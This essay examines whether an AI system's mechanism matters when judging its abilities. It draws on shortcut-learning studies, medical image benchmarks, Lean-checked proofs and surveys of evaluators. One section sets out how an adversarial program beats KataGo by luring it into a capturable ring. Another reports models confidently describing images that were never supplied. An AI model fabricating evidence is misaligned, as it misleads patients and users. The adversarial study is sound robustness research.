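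*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that such models also did better than the physics-based system on record-breaking heat. Earlier in 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues had reported that physics-based forecasts did better than AI ones on record-breaking weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes conflicts like this largely to how forecasts are scored. Physics-based models predict records more often, so they look better when testers count only the occasions when a record occurred. AI models generally look better when the score penalizes false alarms more than misses.

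These studies weaken any general claim that AI can't forecast extremes, but they don't overturn the cyclone experiment, because none of them removed the strongest storms from the training data. A local heat record may also have close counterparts elsewhere in that data, and FourCastNet showed some skill in that situation.

### The fault that the failures reveal

The criticism that these models lack the proper method (a street map, Newton's law or the physics of the atmosphere) doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, because it could be made of all of them. The full version of FourCastNet broke the same physical law as the version that failed, and the Kepler-like network predicted orbits better than the Newton-like one.

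The failures are easier to explain by what the training data left out. A model trained only on efficient routes has had few examples of recovering from a wrong turn, and a model trained without strong tropical storms forecasts them as closer in strength to the weaker ones in its data. Researchers found these limits by changing the relevant condition, without needing to know how a person would do the task. The same approach can also show that a model doesn't have a suspected limit, as it did for the Othello model trained on synthetic games.

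These failures count against some claims about the models but not others. The shortest-route model's failure on detours refuted the claim that it can find its way around Manhattan in general, but not the claim that it gives good directions on ordinary trips. The orbit network predicted orbits well but failed at a related task, which undermines the idea that its accuracy came from a grasp of mechanics that would carry over to other problems.

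### People with bad maps and wrong physics

A defender of the models can object that people, too, can navigate or predict well without an accurate model of the underlying system. A commuter can reach work every day and still draw a map on which the streets don't fit together. Astronomers predicted eclipses long before Newton, and Kepler described orbits precisely without a law of gravitation.

This is a good reply to anyone who says a model without the right map or physics can't really navigate or predict. But it doesn't support the wider claims, because people don't make them about the commuter either. If she gets lost whenever roadworks close her usual street, her friends will say she knows the way to work, not that she knows the city. Similarly, Kepler's ellipses described the paths of the planets but not the forces on them.

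The objection is stronger against the idea that these failures make the models worse than people. Neither the taxi study nor the orbit study tested people. The taxi model gets only a list of turns, with no street signs. A fair comparison would have people who know Manhattan follow dozens of turns in their heads and then name a legal next one. Many would probably lose their place, as the model sometimes does. That would be a reason not to call the model a worse navigator, although a driver relying on it would still get bad directions after a detour.

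## Evidence from systems in use

The taxi models got lost after detours that were rare in their training. In a game, an opponent can deliberately create situations that were rare in training. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and programmers measure the amount of searching in "visits".

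Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a new program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict its replies. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits a move, yet at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the new program. With ten million visits a move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

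In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker loses to amateurs, even though it beats a program that defeats professionals. A Go expert on the team learned its method by studying its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

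### Repairs that did not last

An earlier attack had made KataGo pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers knew what was going wrong, so they added a rule against early passing. That attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games.

The ring has been much harder to deal with. KataGo's developer set a small share of its practice games to start from positions with such rings, and the original attacker's wins dwindled. After the attacker had further training, its win rate rose to 47%.

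In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs: training on more ring positions, nine rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three. The table gives some of the results for KataGo, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the work.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games the attacker won (%) |
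|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97 |
| 2022, before any repair | 10 million | 72 |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27 |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |

The attackers differed, so the rows don't show a steady trend. More searching does help the defender. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, one attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

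To a person, the rings in these attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the kinds it had practised on but not the next variant, which suggests that it has no general rule for rings. Wang and colleagues found a few internal signals that change when a single stone breaks the ring, but these are far from enough to identify the faulty procedure. Other leading Go programs share the weakness, and *Adversarial policies in Go* points out that they all used the same type of network. A program with a different type of network was also vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself.

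### Which claim about Go survives

KataGo still beats the best human players in ordinary games. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played it in 2026, he received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the chances roughly equal, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports. But KataGo does not play well against every opponent who follows the rules, and games against normal opponents would not have revealed this, however many it won.

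The attack doesn't show that KataGo is a worse player than the amateurs who beat the attacker. The attacker had trained against KataGo, not the amateurs, and nobody has let a program practise at such length against a frozen copy of a person. A person, unlike a frozen copy, could also change tactics after the first loss. Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training an opponent to look for one, not by observing that KataGo chooses its moves differently from people.

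### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on an X-ray

In 2020, several groups reported AI systems that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built similar systems to find out what the systems relied on.

The usual training data for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays came from two collections. One held 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a single American hospital, and the other held 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, mostly from figures in scientific papers. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis, whether or not it had anything to do with disease. Models trained on these images did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

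The researchers then altered individual images. X-rays usually carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. When the researchers pasted a marker from an X-ray with COVID-19 onto one without it, the models' predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the collections.

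DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the poor results in Spain. Simpler models did no better. Some of the Spanish patients might have had COVID-19 that didn't show on their X-rays, but counting only those whose X-rays a radiologist had found abnormal didn't close the gap.

Testing a model in a new hospital can still miss a shortcut. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even in new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can gain accuracy in both by relying partly on sex. A doctor who already knows the patient is a man would learn nothing from that part of the model's answer. Test data have to break the particular link the model may be using, in this case the one between sex and disease.

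### Medical questions without the picture

Newer models take in both text and images, and developers test them on exam questions about scans and photographs. A simple check is to ask the questions without the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried this with six models on questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the image.

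In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on 7,706 questions from six datasets. They then built a set of 1,000 questions from which they had tried to remove the shortcuts.

| Questions | Models | Correct with image (%) | Correct without image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| NEJM questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
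| Six datasets | Average of 13 open models | 62.6 | 54.0 |
| Set with fewer shortcuts | Models in the *MedQA-MM* study | 26.6 | 5.2 |

Some of the success without images reflects real medical skill, though not skill at reading scans. Exam questions often describe the patient's symptoms and history, and a good doctor could sometimes name the disease from those alone.

Other ways of reaching the answer are harder to defend. On the questions that needed the image, GPT-5 got 37.7% right without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20%. The familiar combination of options seems to have helped it guess, much as the questioner's face helped Clever Hans. In the *MedQA-MM* study, the models got 29.7% right when they saw only the answer options. In 306 questions the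 right option was longer or more detailed than the others, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points when the researchers removed this difference. Human candidates also use this cue, so discounting answers that rely on it is not a bias against machines.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer. This low score is the best of the six results, because a medical assistant should refuse when the image is missing.

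### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing images, it reported diseases more often than normal results, and its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. A user whose upload had failed might get such a diagnosis with no warning that the image was missing.

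The same paper reports that four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six visual tests without the images. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 80% with images would keep about 63% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

In another, more conclusive experiment, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it did better than every leading model and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

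This model certainly doesn't read X-rays, so a high score on ReXVQA can't by itself show that another model does. For a system that has been trained on questions like these, *q* in the earlier calculation (the chance of getting the score without the ability) is close to 1, so the tester learns almost nothing from the result. The argument requires only that a model's answer depend on the X-ray, not that the model examine it as a radiologist would. A radiologist who answered from the referral letter without opening the scan would fail the same requirement.

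### What removing the image does not show

The evidence against these scores is mostly undercutting, and both *Mirage* and *MedQA-MM* state that they don't claim models never use images. Another experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that the models often do. The researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they describe as a sign of brittleness. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers, at least 83.3% of which were now wrong, so it could have scored no more than 16.7%. GPT-5 must therefore have changed its answer to fit the new image in at least a third of cases.

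Attempts to clean up the tests introduce another distortion. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of each test. On what remained of a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's score with images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%. The questions had up to five options, so 15.4% may be worse than guessing, probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The low score shows how easily the wording can mislead the model, but it doesn't fairly measure how well the model sees. The same caution applies to the 5.2% in the table.

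Comparisons with doctors can also mislead. On *NeuroQA* (2026), a test about brain scans, a model that was not shown the images scored 49.4%, and clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of the questions. Chance was 39.5%, only 9.4 points below the clinicians' average, so matching them on this test is not a great achievement.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof can be checked without knowing how anyone found it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s.

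The statement concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. VP ≠ VNP implies that no such limit holds for the permanent.

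Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the accepted rules. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* calls the assurance from such programs "ironclad". The check is the same whether the author is a professor, a language model or a program that strings symbols together at random. A proof reached by guessing is still a proof, unlike a correct diagnosis reached by guessing, which is not a reading of the scan. The mechanism is therefore irrelevant to the claim that a system produced a valid proof of this statement.

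A person still has to make sure that the computer checked the right statement. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) give the example of Fermat's last theorem, that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Here the natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version starts them at 0, then 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup> is a solution, and a computer will correctly certify that the formal statement is false. Reading the formal statement and its definitions takes much less work than reading the whole proof, but somebody who knows the subject has to do it.

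### What a checked proof leaves open

One correct proof doesn't show how reliably a system can prove things. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a statement on each attempt. With 500 independent attempts and an automatic checker to reject the failures, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one valid proof. That proof is correct however many attempts it took, but judging the model's reliability also requires knowing how many attempts it made.

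The proof checker Lean also accepts a valid proof whether a model discovered it or retrieved it. OpenAI researchers once said that a model had solved a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős when it had only found a published solution. In contrast, The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously" in January 2026, without taking an existing solution from the literature.

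It can also be unclear who deserves the credit. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that a debate about how much people and machines had each contributed began when OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. One of the mathematicians involved compared the moment to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue. The comparison with games misses an advantage of the mathematical systems. If all of a system's proofs go through a checker, a blind spot can only leave a problem unsolved, whereas one like KataGo's can lose a game.

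A proof can be valid without explaining anything. Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians form an early impression of an argument, which they call its smell, from signs such as whether it has a clear strategy. They expect that AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight. In 2024, for example, the program AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics is about understanding and not just about getting answers. This argument concerns the purpose of proofs and doesn't weaken the claim that AI can produce them.

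### Tao's "artificial general cleverness"

In December 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao accepted that AI was succeeding at more and more kinds of hard problem, but he declined to call it intelligent. In a post on Mastodon, he suggested the term "artificial general cleverness" for the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These means might involve chance or brute force, be ungrounded, fallible or impossible to interpret, or go back to similar tricks in the training data. He compared the result to a magic trick that loses its wonder once one learns how it works.

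Tao grants many task claims here, and by using the word "general" he also grants a good deal of generality. Because of the methods involved, he denies that the successes come from "true" intelligence, which is closest to denying a process claim. This isn't mechanistic chauvinism as Millière and Rathkopf define it, because he doesn't conclude from the strange methods that the success must be narrow. His position is more like that of Block, who denied that a machine that could hold any conversation was intelligent.

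Tao's list of faults is less convincing as a test of intelligence. People also make mistakes, rely on trial and error and reuse tricks they learned from others, and whether a method can be interpreted depends partly on how much its observers know. Tao doesn't say which of these faults would rule out intelligence, so a reader can't tell what a machine would have to change to count as intelligent. But his practical advice doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. He observes that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but much less in AI, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other in AI.

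Tao's view of what AI can do has since changed quickly. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach for an AI working entirely alone. By September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a declaration about AI companies' approach to the subject. It states that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics" (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

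The March paper leaves the question of intelligence more open than the December post does. Klowden and Tao would still hesitate to call such work genuinely intelligent thought, but they write that the success of these methods obliges people to reconsider what intelligence and creativity are. They also ask whether people would have to move the goalposts again if AI learned to explain and defend its own proofs.

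*Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a set of slides for an October talk, describes the limits of AI by task rather than by method. Tao says that people can now use AI to solve many open problems fairly quickly, increasingly often without expertise, although most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with enormous amounts of computation. He contrasts this with AI's performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Testers can check these claims, unlike a verdict about true intelligence.

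### When checking can stand in for knowing the mechanism

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Tao's slides partly explain this gap. Because a computer can check proofs, developers can train models on the results at a huge scale, and users can discard the bad proofs.

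Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model can do tasks that lack both advantages, such as judging a scan or a business plan. Its mathematical ability may depend heavily on a kind of training that isn't available for those tasks.

The timing of the check also matters. A mathematician can run Lean before relying on a proof. The result of a Go game is just as clear, but it comes after the last move, too late to avoid the trap. KataGo's long record of wins was accurate, but it did not reveal KataGo's weakness to the ring. A diagnosis may remain in doubt for months, and by then the patient may have had the wrong treatment.

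People who have to act before they can check an answer need some other reason to trust it, and knowledge of the mechanism can provide one. Partial knowledge can be enough. DeGrave and colleagues learned something decisive about COVID-19 detectors by swapping a letter on an X-ray, and testers can remove the image from a question without access to the model's internals. Both experiments test whether the answer depends on the evidence that is supposed to support it, not how closely the model resembles a radiologist.

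Checking can replace this knowledge only where it takes little effort. Running a finished formal proof through Lean takes far less effort than finding the proof. A hospital could also have a radiologist read every scan to check the model's answers, but the radiologist would then be doing all the work that the model was supposed to save.

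## Studies of the people who judge

The charge of mechanistic chauvinism is partly a claim about how evaluators judge AI. Psychologists could test this claim by showing experts the same performance with different explanations of how it was produced, but there appears to be no such published experiment. The nearest evidence comes from studies of the general public and surveys of researchers.

### Efficient mice and lucky mice

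In *Outcome or Strategy?* (2016), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues showed people short animations of a mouse searching a maze for food and asked them to rate its intelligence from 1 to 5. The mouse was supposed to know the layout but not where the food was. Some mice searched efficiently. Others found the food sooner because the researchers had programmed them with information about its location, but to viewers they just looked lucky.

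In a laboratory experiment, 12 participants gave efficient mice an average rating of 4.7 when the mice found the food quickly and 4.6 when they searched longer. They gave lucky mice an average of 3.9. The results were more mixed among 30 people recruited online, of whom 19 judged mainly by strategy and 11 mainly by outcome. Those 11 rated efficient mice about 1.5 points higher when the search happened to end quickly.

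These samples are tiny, but Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Plans or Outcomes*, again found in three experiments that people judged by both the plan and the outcome. They suggest that people judge by plans when they have enough information and can spare the mental effort, and otherwise by outcomes.

So people care how someone reached a result. But a good plan here meant an efficient one, and no mouse searched efficiently in a way that a person would find alien, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people would have rated such a mouse lower.

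### The same moves from two programs

In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) let people see the mechanism itself. Online participants, most of whom had never programmed, first learned a simple language of blocks such as "move forward" and "if path to right". They then watched two programs steer a robot through the same maze and chose the "better" one.

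In some trials the robots made the same moves, but one program could solve many more mazes than the other. For example, one program could follow a path that turned right, while the other, almost identical, could only reach a goal straight ahead. In other trials the programs differed in speed or length. In the second experiment, some participants instead had to choose the program that "solves more mazes". The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the faster, shorter or more general program.

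| Difference between the programs | First experiment: "better" | Second experiment: "better" | Second experiment: "solves more mazes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is faster | 96 | 88 | 60 |
| One is shorter | 89 | 66 | 44 |
| One solves more mazes | 62 | 62 | 63 |

The preference for the more general program was modest, and people did no better when told to look for generality. This suggests that many had trouble working out which program was more general, even though the programs in the second experiment had at most eight blocks inside a repeating loop. Judging the generality of a huge neural network from a partial account of it is much harder.

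When participants were asked which of two programs solved more mazes, and the programs differed in length but could solve equally many, they chose the longer one 56% of the time. A chauvinist makes a similar mistake by treating an irrelevant feature of a mechanism as a sign of how far it generalises. But participants had to pick one program, so a slight preference may mean little, and the irrelevant feature was length rather than a lack of resemblance to human thought. The results are consistent with people valuing generality but being poor at recognising it.

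### Explaining how language models work

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos of up to five minutes, or no video. One video explained how language models generate text, another presented the models as tools, and a third presented them as companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities.

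The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 across the other three groups. The video about mechanisms had no detectable effect on these ratings. The three groups without the companion video still gave cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, an average rating of 4.47.

This is some evidence that people don't generally tend to deny abilities when they learn about an unfamiliar mechanism. The evidence is limited because the video didn't contrast the models' methods with human ones, and participants who already knew roughly how the models worked may have learned little from it.

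In a second study, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system. Some of its answers contained contradictory claims, for example that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the authorities have banned diving there. People who had seen the video about mechanisms were less likely to rely on these answers. This caution is sensible because it responds to a fault in the answer.

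Some explanations can raise people's opinion of a system. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) cites evidence that greater transparency made systems seem more intelligent. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes a study in which both computer-science students and non-experts read humanlike minds into AI, especially when its explanations were in ordinary language.

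This credit may rest on a misunderstanding, however. According to *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), people misjudge which steps in a model's written reasoning depend on which others. A judge who trusts a model because its reasoning reads like a person's may be crediting it with a mechanism it doesn't have, as with Claude's remark about carrying the 1.

### Why an AI label is not a mechanism

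In another common experiment, two groups read the same text or advice, and the researchers tell one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. People often rate the version labeled as AI lower, though not always. This can show prejudice against AI, but it doesn't show mechanistic chauvinism, because the label doesn't describe how the AI produced the text. A reader may value a poem less because nobody lived through what it describes, or trust medical advice less because no doctor will answer for it. The label can also legitimately change what readers infer from a good answer, since an AI may have seen the question before.

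People also judge humans and AI differently when they swap roles. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to generate money, and the person chose to hack banks. When participants rated how much each had caused the outcome, the person averaged 92 and the AI 25. The paper suggests that people may use different principles to identify causes when AI is involved. But these ratings concern responsibility rather than capability, and the person in this story also made the more harmful decision.

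To find a mechanism effect, researchers would have to keep the AI label fixed and change only the account of how the system works.

### What researchers believe about language models

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022. They report answers from 327 people who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language.

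So some researchers thought such a model could understand language but would not have accepted its test scores as a measure of that understanding. This may reflect concern about shortcuts rather than chauvinism, but the survey didn't ask for their reasons.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking for reasons in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they collected 303 complete survey responses from researchers in fields including NLP, machine learning and neuroscience. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. Respondents also selected the criteria that mattered to their idea of intelligence and those they thought the systems lacked.

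| Criterion | Matters for intelligence (%) | Lacking in current systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86 | 54 |
| Reasoning | 83 | 59 |
| Adaptability | 83 | 55 |
| Understanding | 57 | 36 |
| Consciousness | 35 | 63 |
| Having a body | 23 | 53 |

Most of these researchers did not require a body or consciousness. Their most popular criterion was generalisation, which Millière and Rathkopf also consider decisive. But the survey doesn't show why 54% thought the systems lacked it. Having seen models fail on altered questions would be a good reason, but inferring it from how models work, by predicting the next word, would be much like a chauvinist's reasoning.

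A few of the responses hint at a bias towards living things. More respondents called ants intelligent than chatbots built on language models, and amoebas were the only living things listed that ranked below the chatbots. One respondent wrote that the scale of intelligence is by definition centred on humans. But someone who values adaptability might favour ants because they cope with a changing physical world.

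About 56% of students called the systems intelligent, compared with 23% of senior researchers. People whose goal was to build intelligent technology were also more likely to call them intelligent. Senior researchers may know more about the systems' weaknesses or may be more attached to older ideas of intelligence, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Højer and colleagues suggest that opinion had moved in the models' favour since 2022, because only 36% of their respondents ticked understanding as something that systems like ChatGPT lack. This is weak evidence, as the 2022 question was about what some model could do in principle, and an unticked box may mean only that the respondent wasn't sure. Of Højer and colleagues' respondents, 47% didn't tick a body.

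The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports on another survey from this period, which asked about methods more directly. In it, 60% of respondents thought that at least half of a system's methods would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit symbols and rules, for it to think like a human. Their answer could reflect a prejudice about how thinking must work or a forecast based on the failures of neural networks. All these surveys predate the mathematical results of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what researchers believe now.

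### Researchers who make process the test

Some researchers openly judge intelligence by process. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), Richardson, Varlet and colleagues argue that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished answer is only a trace of this activity. They list seven features of the activity, including tolerating uncertainty, deciding which problems are worthwhile and being answerable to others.

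Yet they don't require AI to use the human algorithm, a requirement they say is neither attainable nor desirable. They find the same cycle of trial and revision in a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest, so a machine could meet their standard by very unfamiliar means.

Under Richardson and colleagues' definition, a system that solved every new problem at the first attempt would still not count as intelligent. A human expert may also solve a routine problem without any visible trial and error. Richardson and colleagues can accept this because they use "intelligence" to mean an activity, not a stored competence. But using their seven features to predict where a model will fail requires evidence that systems without those features generalise less well.

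They do cite evidence on whether one such process, debate between copies of a model, improves the answers. Debate doesn't reliably do better than having one model answer several times and taking its most common answer, given the same amount of computation. This is a good reason to doubt the value of the debate, however humanlike it looks.

### Chess and the AI effect

The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that people saw mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it.

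People who stopped treating mastery of chess as a sign of general intelligence in a machine may have been protecting their own status, or they may have learned something about chess. Human champions can usually plan, learn and reason about much else, so it was natural to expect that a machine would need broad abilities to beat them. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else, so it was reasonable for people to change their minds.

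The second reading also explains why playing chess well can still count in a person's favour. Nobody can search millions of positions a second, so a person who plays well must be doing something else. But learning how Deep Blue worked was no reason to deny that it could play chess, and anyone who denied it was rejecting a claim only about whether the machine could do the task.

I find the second reading more convincing for Deep Blue, but it doesn't automatically apply to language models. A single language model may translate, write software and prove theorems, so a critic can't dismiss it on the same grounds as Deep Blue. Terence Tao's comparison of AI's successes to a magic trick could come from either learning or bias. The two would be easier to tell apart if critics said in advance which success would change their minds, and why.

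The historical evidence is also mostly anecdotal, since remarks by Bostrom and McCarthy don't show how many people changed their standards. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a study in which exposure to language models changed which attributes people considered uniquely human, but that result also fits both readings. Opinion can also move the other way. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) observes that quotation marks around AI "reasoning" were more common in 2024 and may now seem churlish, after an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but the essay still calls the science far from settled.

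### Users who may give too much credit

Many users seem to have the opposite tendency. Imagining the Digital Future's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) surveyed 500 American adults who had used language models. Asked about the model they used most, 70% felt it acted as if it understood them at least a small amount of the time, and 69% that it showed a capacity to think and reason. About half thought the models they used were smarter than themselves.

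These figures are weaker evidence of over-attribution than they look. "Acts like it understands you" describes behaviour, and only 13% said that the model acted this way much of the time. Someone who calls a chatbot smarter may mean only that it knows more facts, which is probably true. In the video experiment, people rated the models' emotional capacities very low, at 1.62 out of 7 among those who hadn't seen the companion video.

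There is better evidence that fluent language encourages people to credit AI with too much. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They argue that it may happen even when people know the speaker is a computer, and that experts also slip into language that assumes AI understands, which is the point in dispute. Even a plain translation tool can have some of this effect. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), people who rated such a tool's output more highly also tended to rate the tool as more intelligent, and those who rated it as more intelligent were more inclined to credit it with abilities such as planning. These are correlations, so they don't show which judgement came first.

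Evaluators may underrate AI systems even if users overrate them, so over-attribution by users doesn't refute the charge of chauvinism against evaluators. It does give evaluators a reason to be cautious, and that caution is hard to tell apart from a habit of marking down whatever looks strange.

### An experiment that would test the charge

Researchers could test expert evaluators with small adding programs when they know exactly which numbers each program can add. Every evaluator would see the same score and the same sample of answers from a program labelled as AI. One group would read that the program adds in columns and carries, and another that it uses rotations and works for the same numbers as the column method. A third would read that it looks up stored sums, and a fourth would get no description. The descriptions should be equally long and clear, since people may react to complexity.

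Each expert would then predict the program's accuracy on longer numbers, and the researchers would run the program to check. Lower predictions for rotation than for column addition would suggest chauvinism. Experts would be right to predict lower accuracy for the stored table than for column addition, and predicting equal accuracy would be the opposite error. The researchers would need about 175 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups.

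Experts might trust column addition more only because they know its track record. To test this, the researchers should show each group that its program succeeds on the longer numbers, then ask for predictions about further sums of the same length. If the experts were only being cautious, the gap between the predictions should close. If they still predicted worse results for the program that used rotations, that would be good evidence of mechanistic chauvinism.
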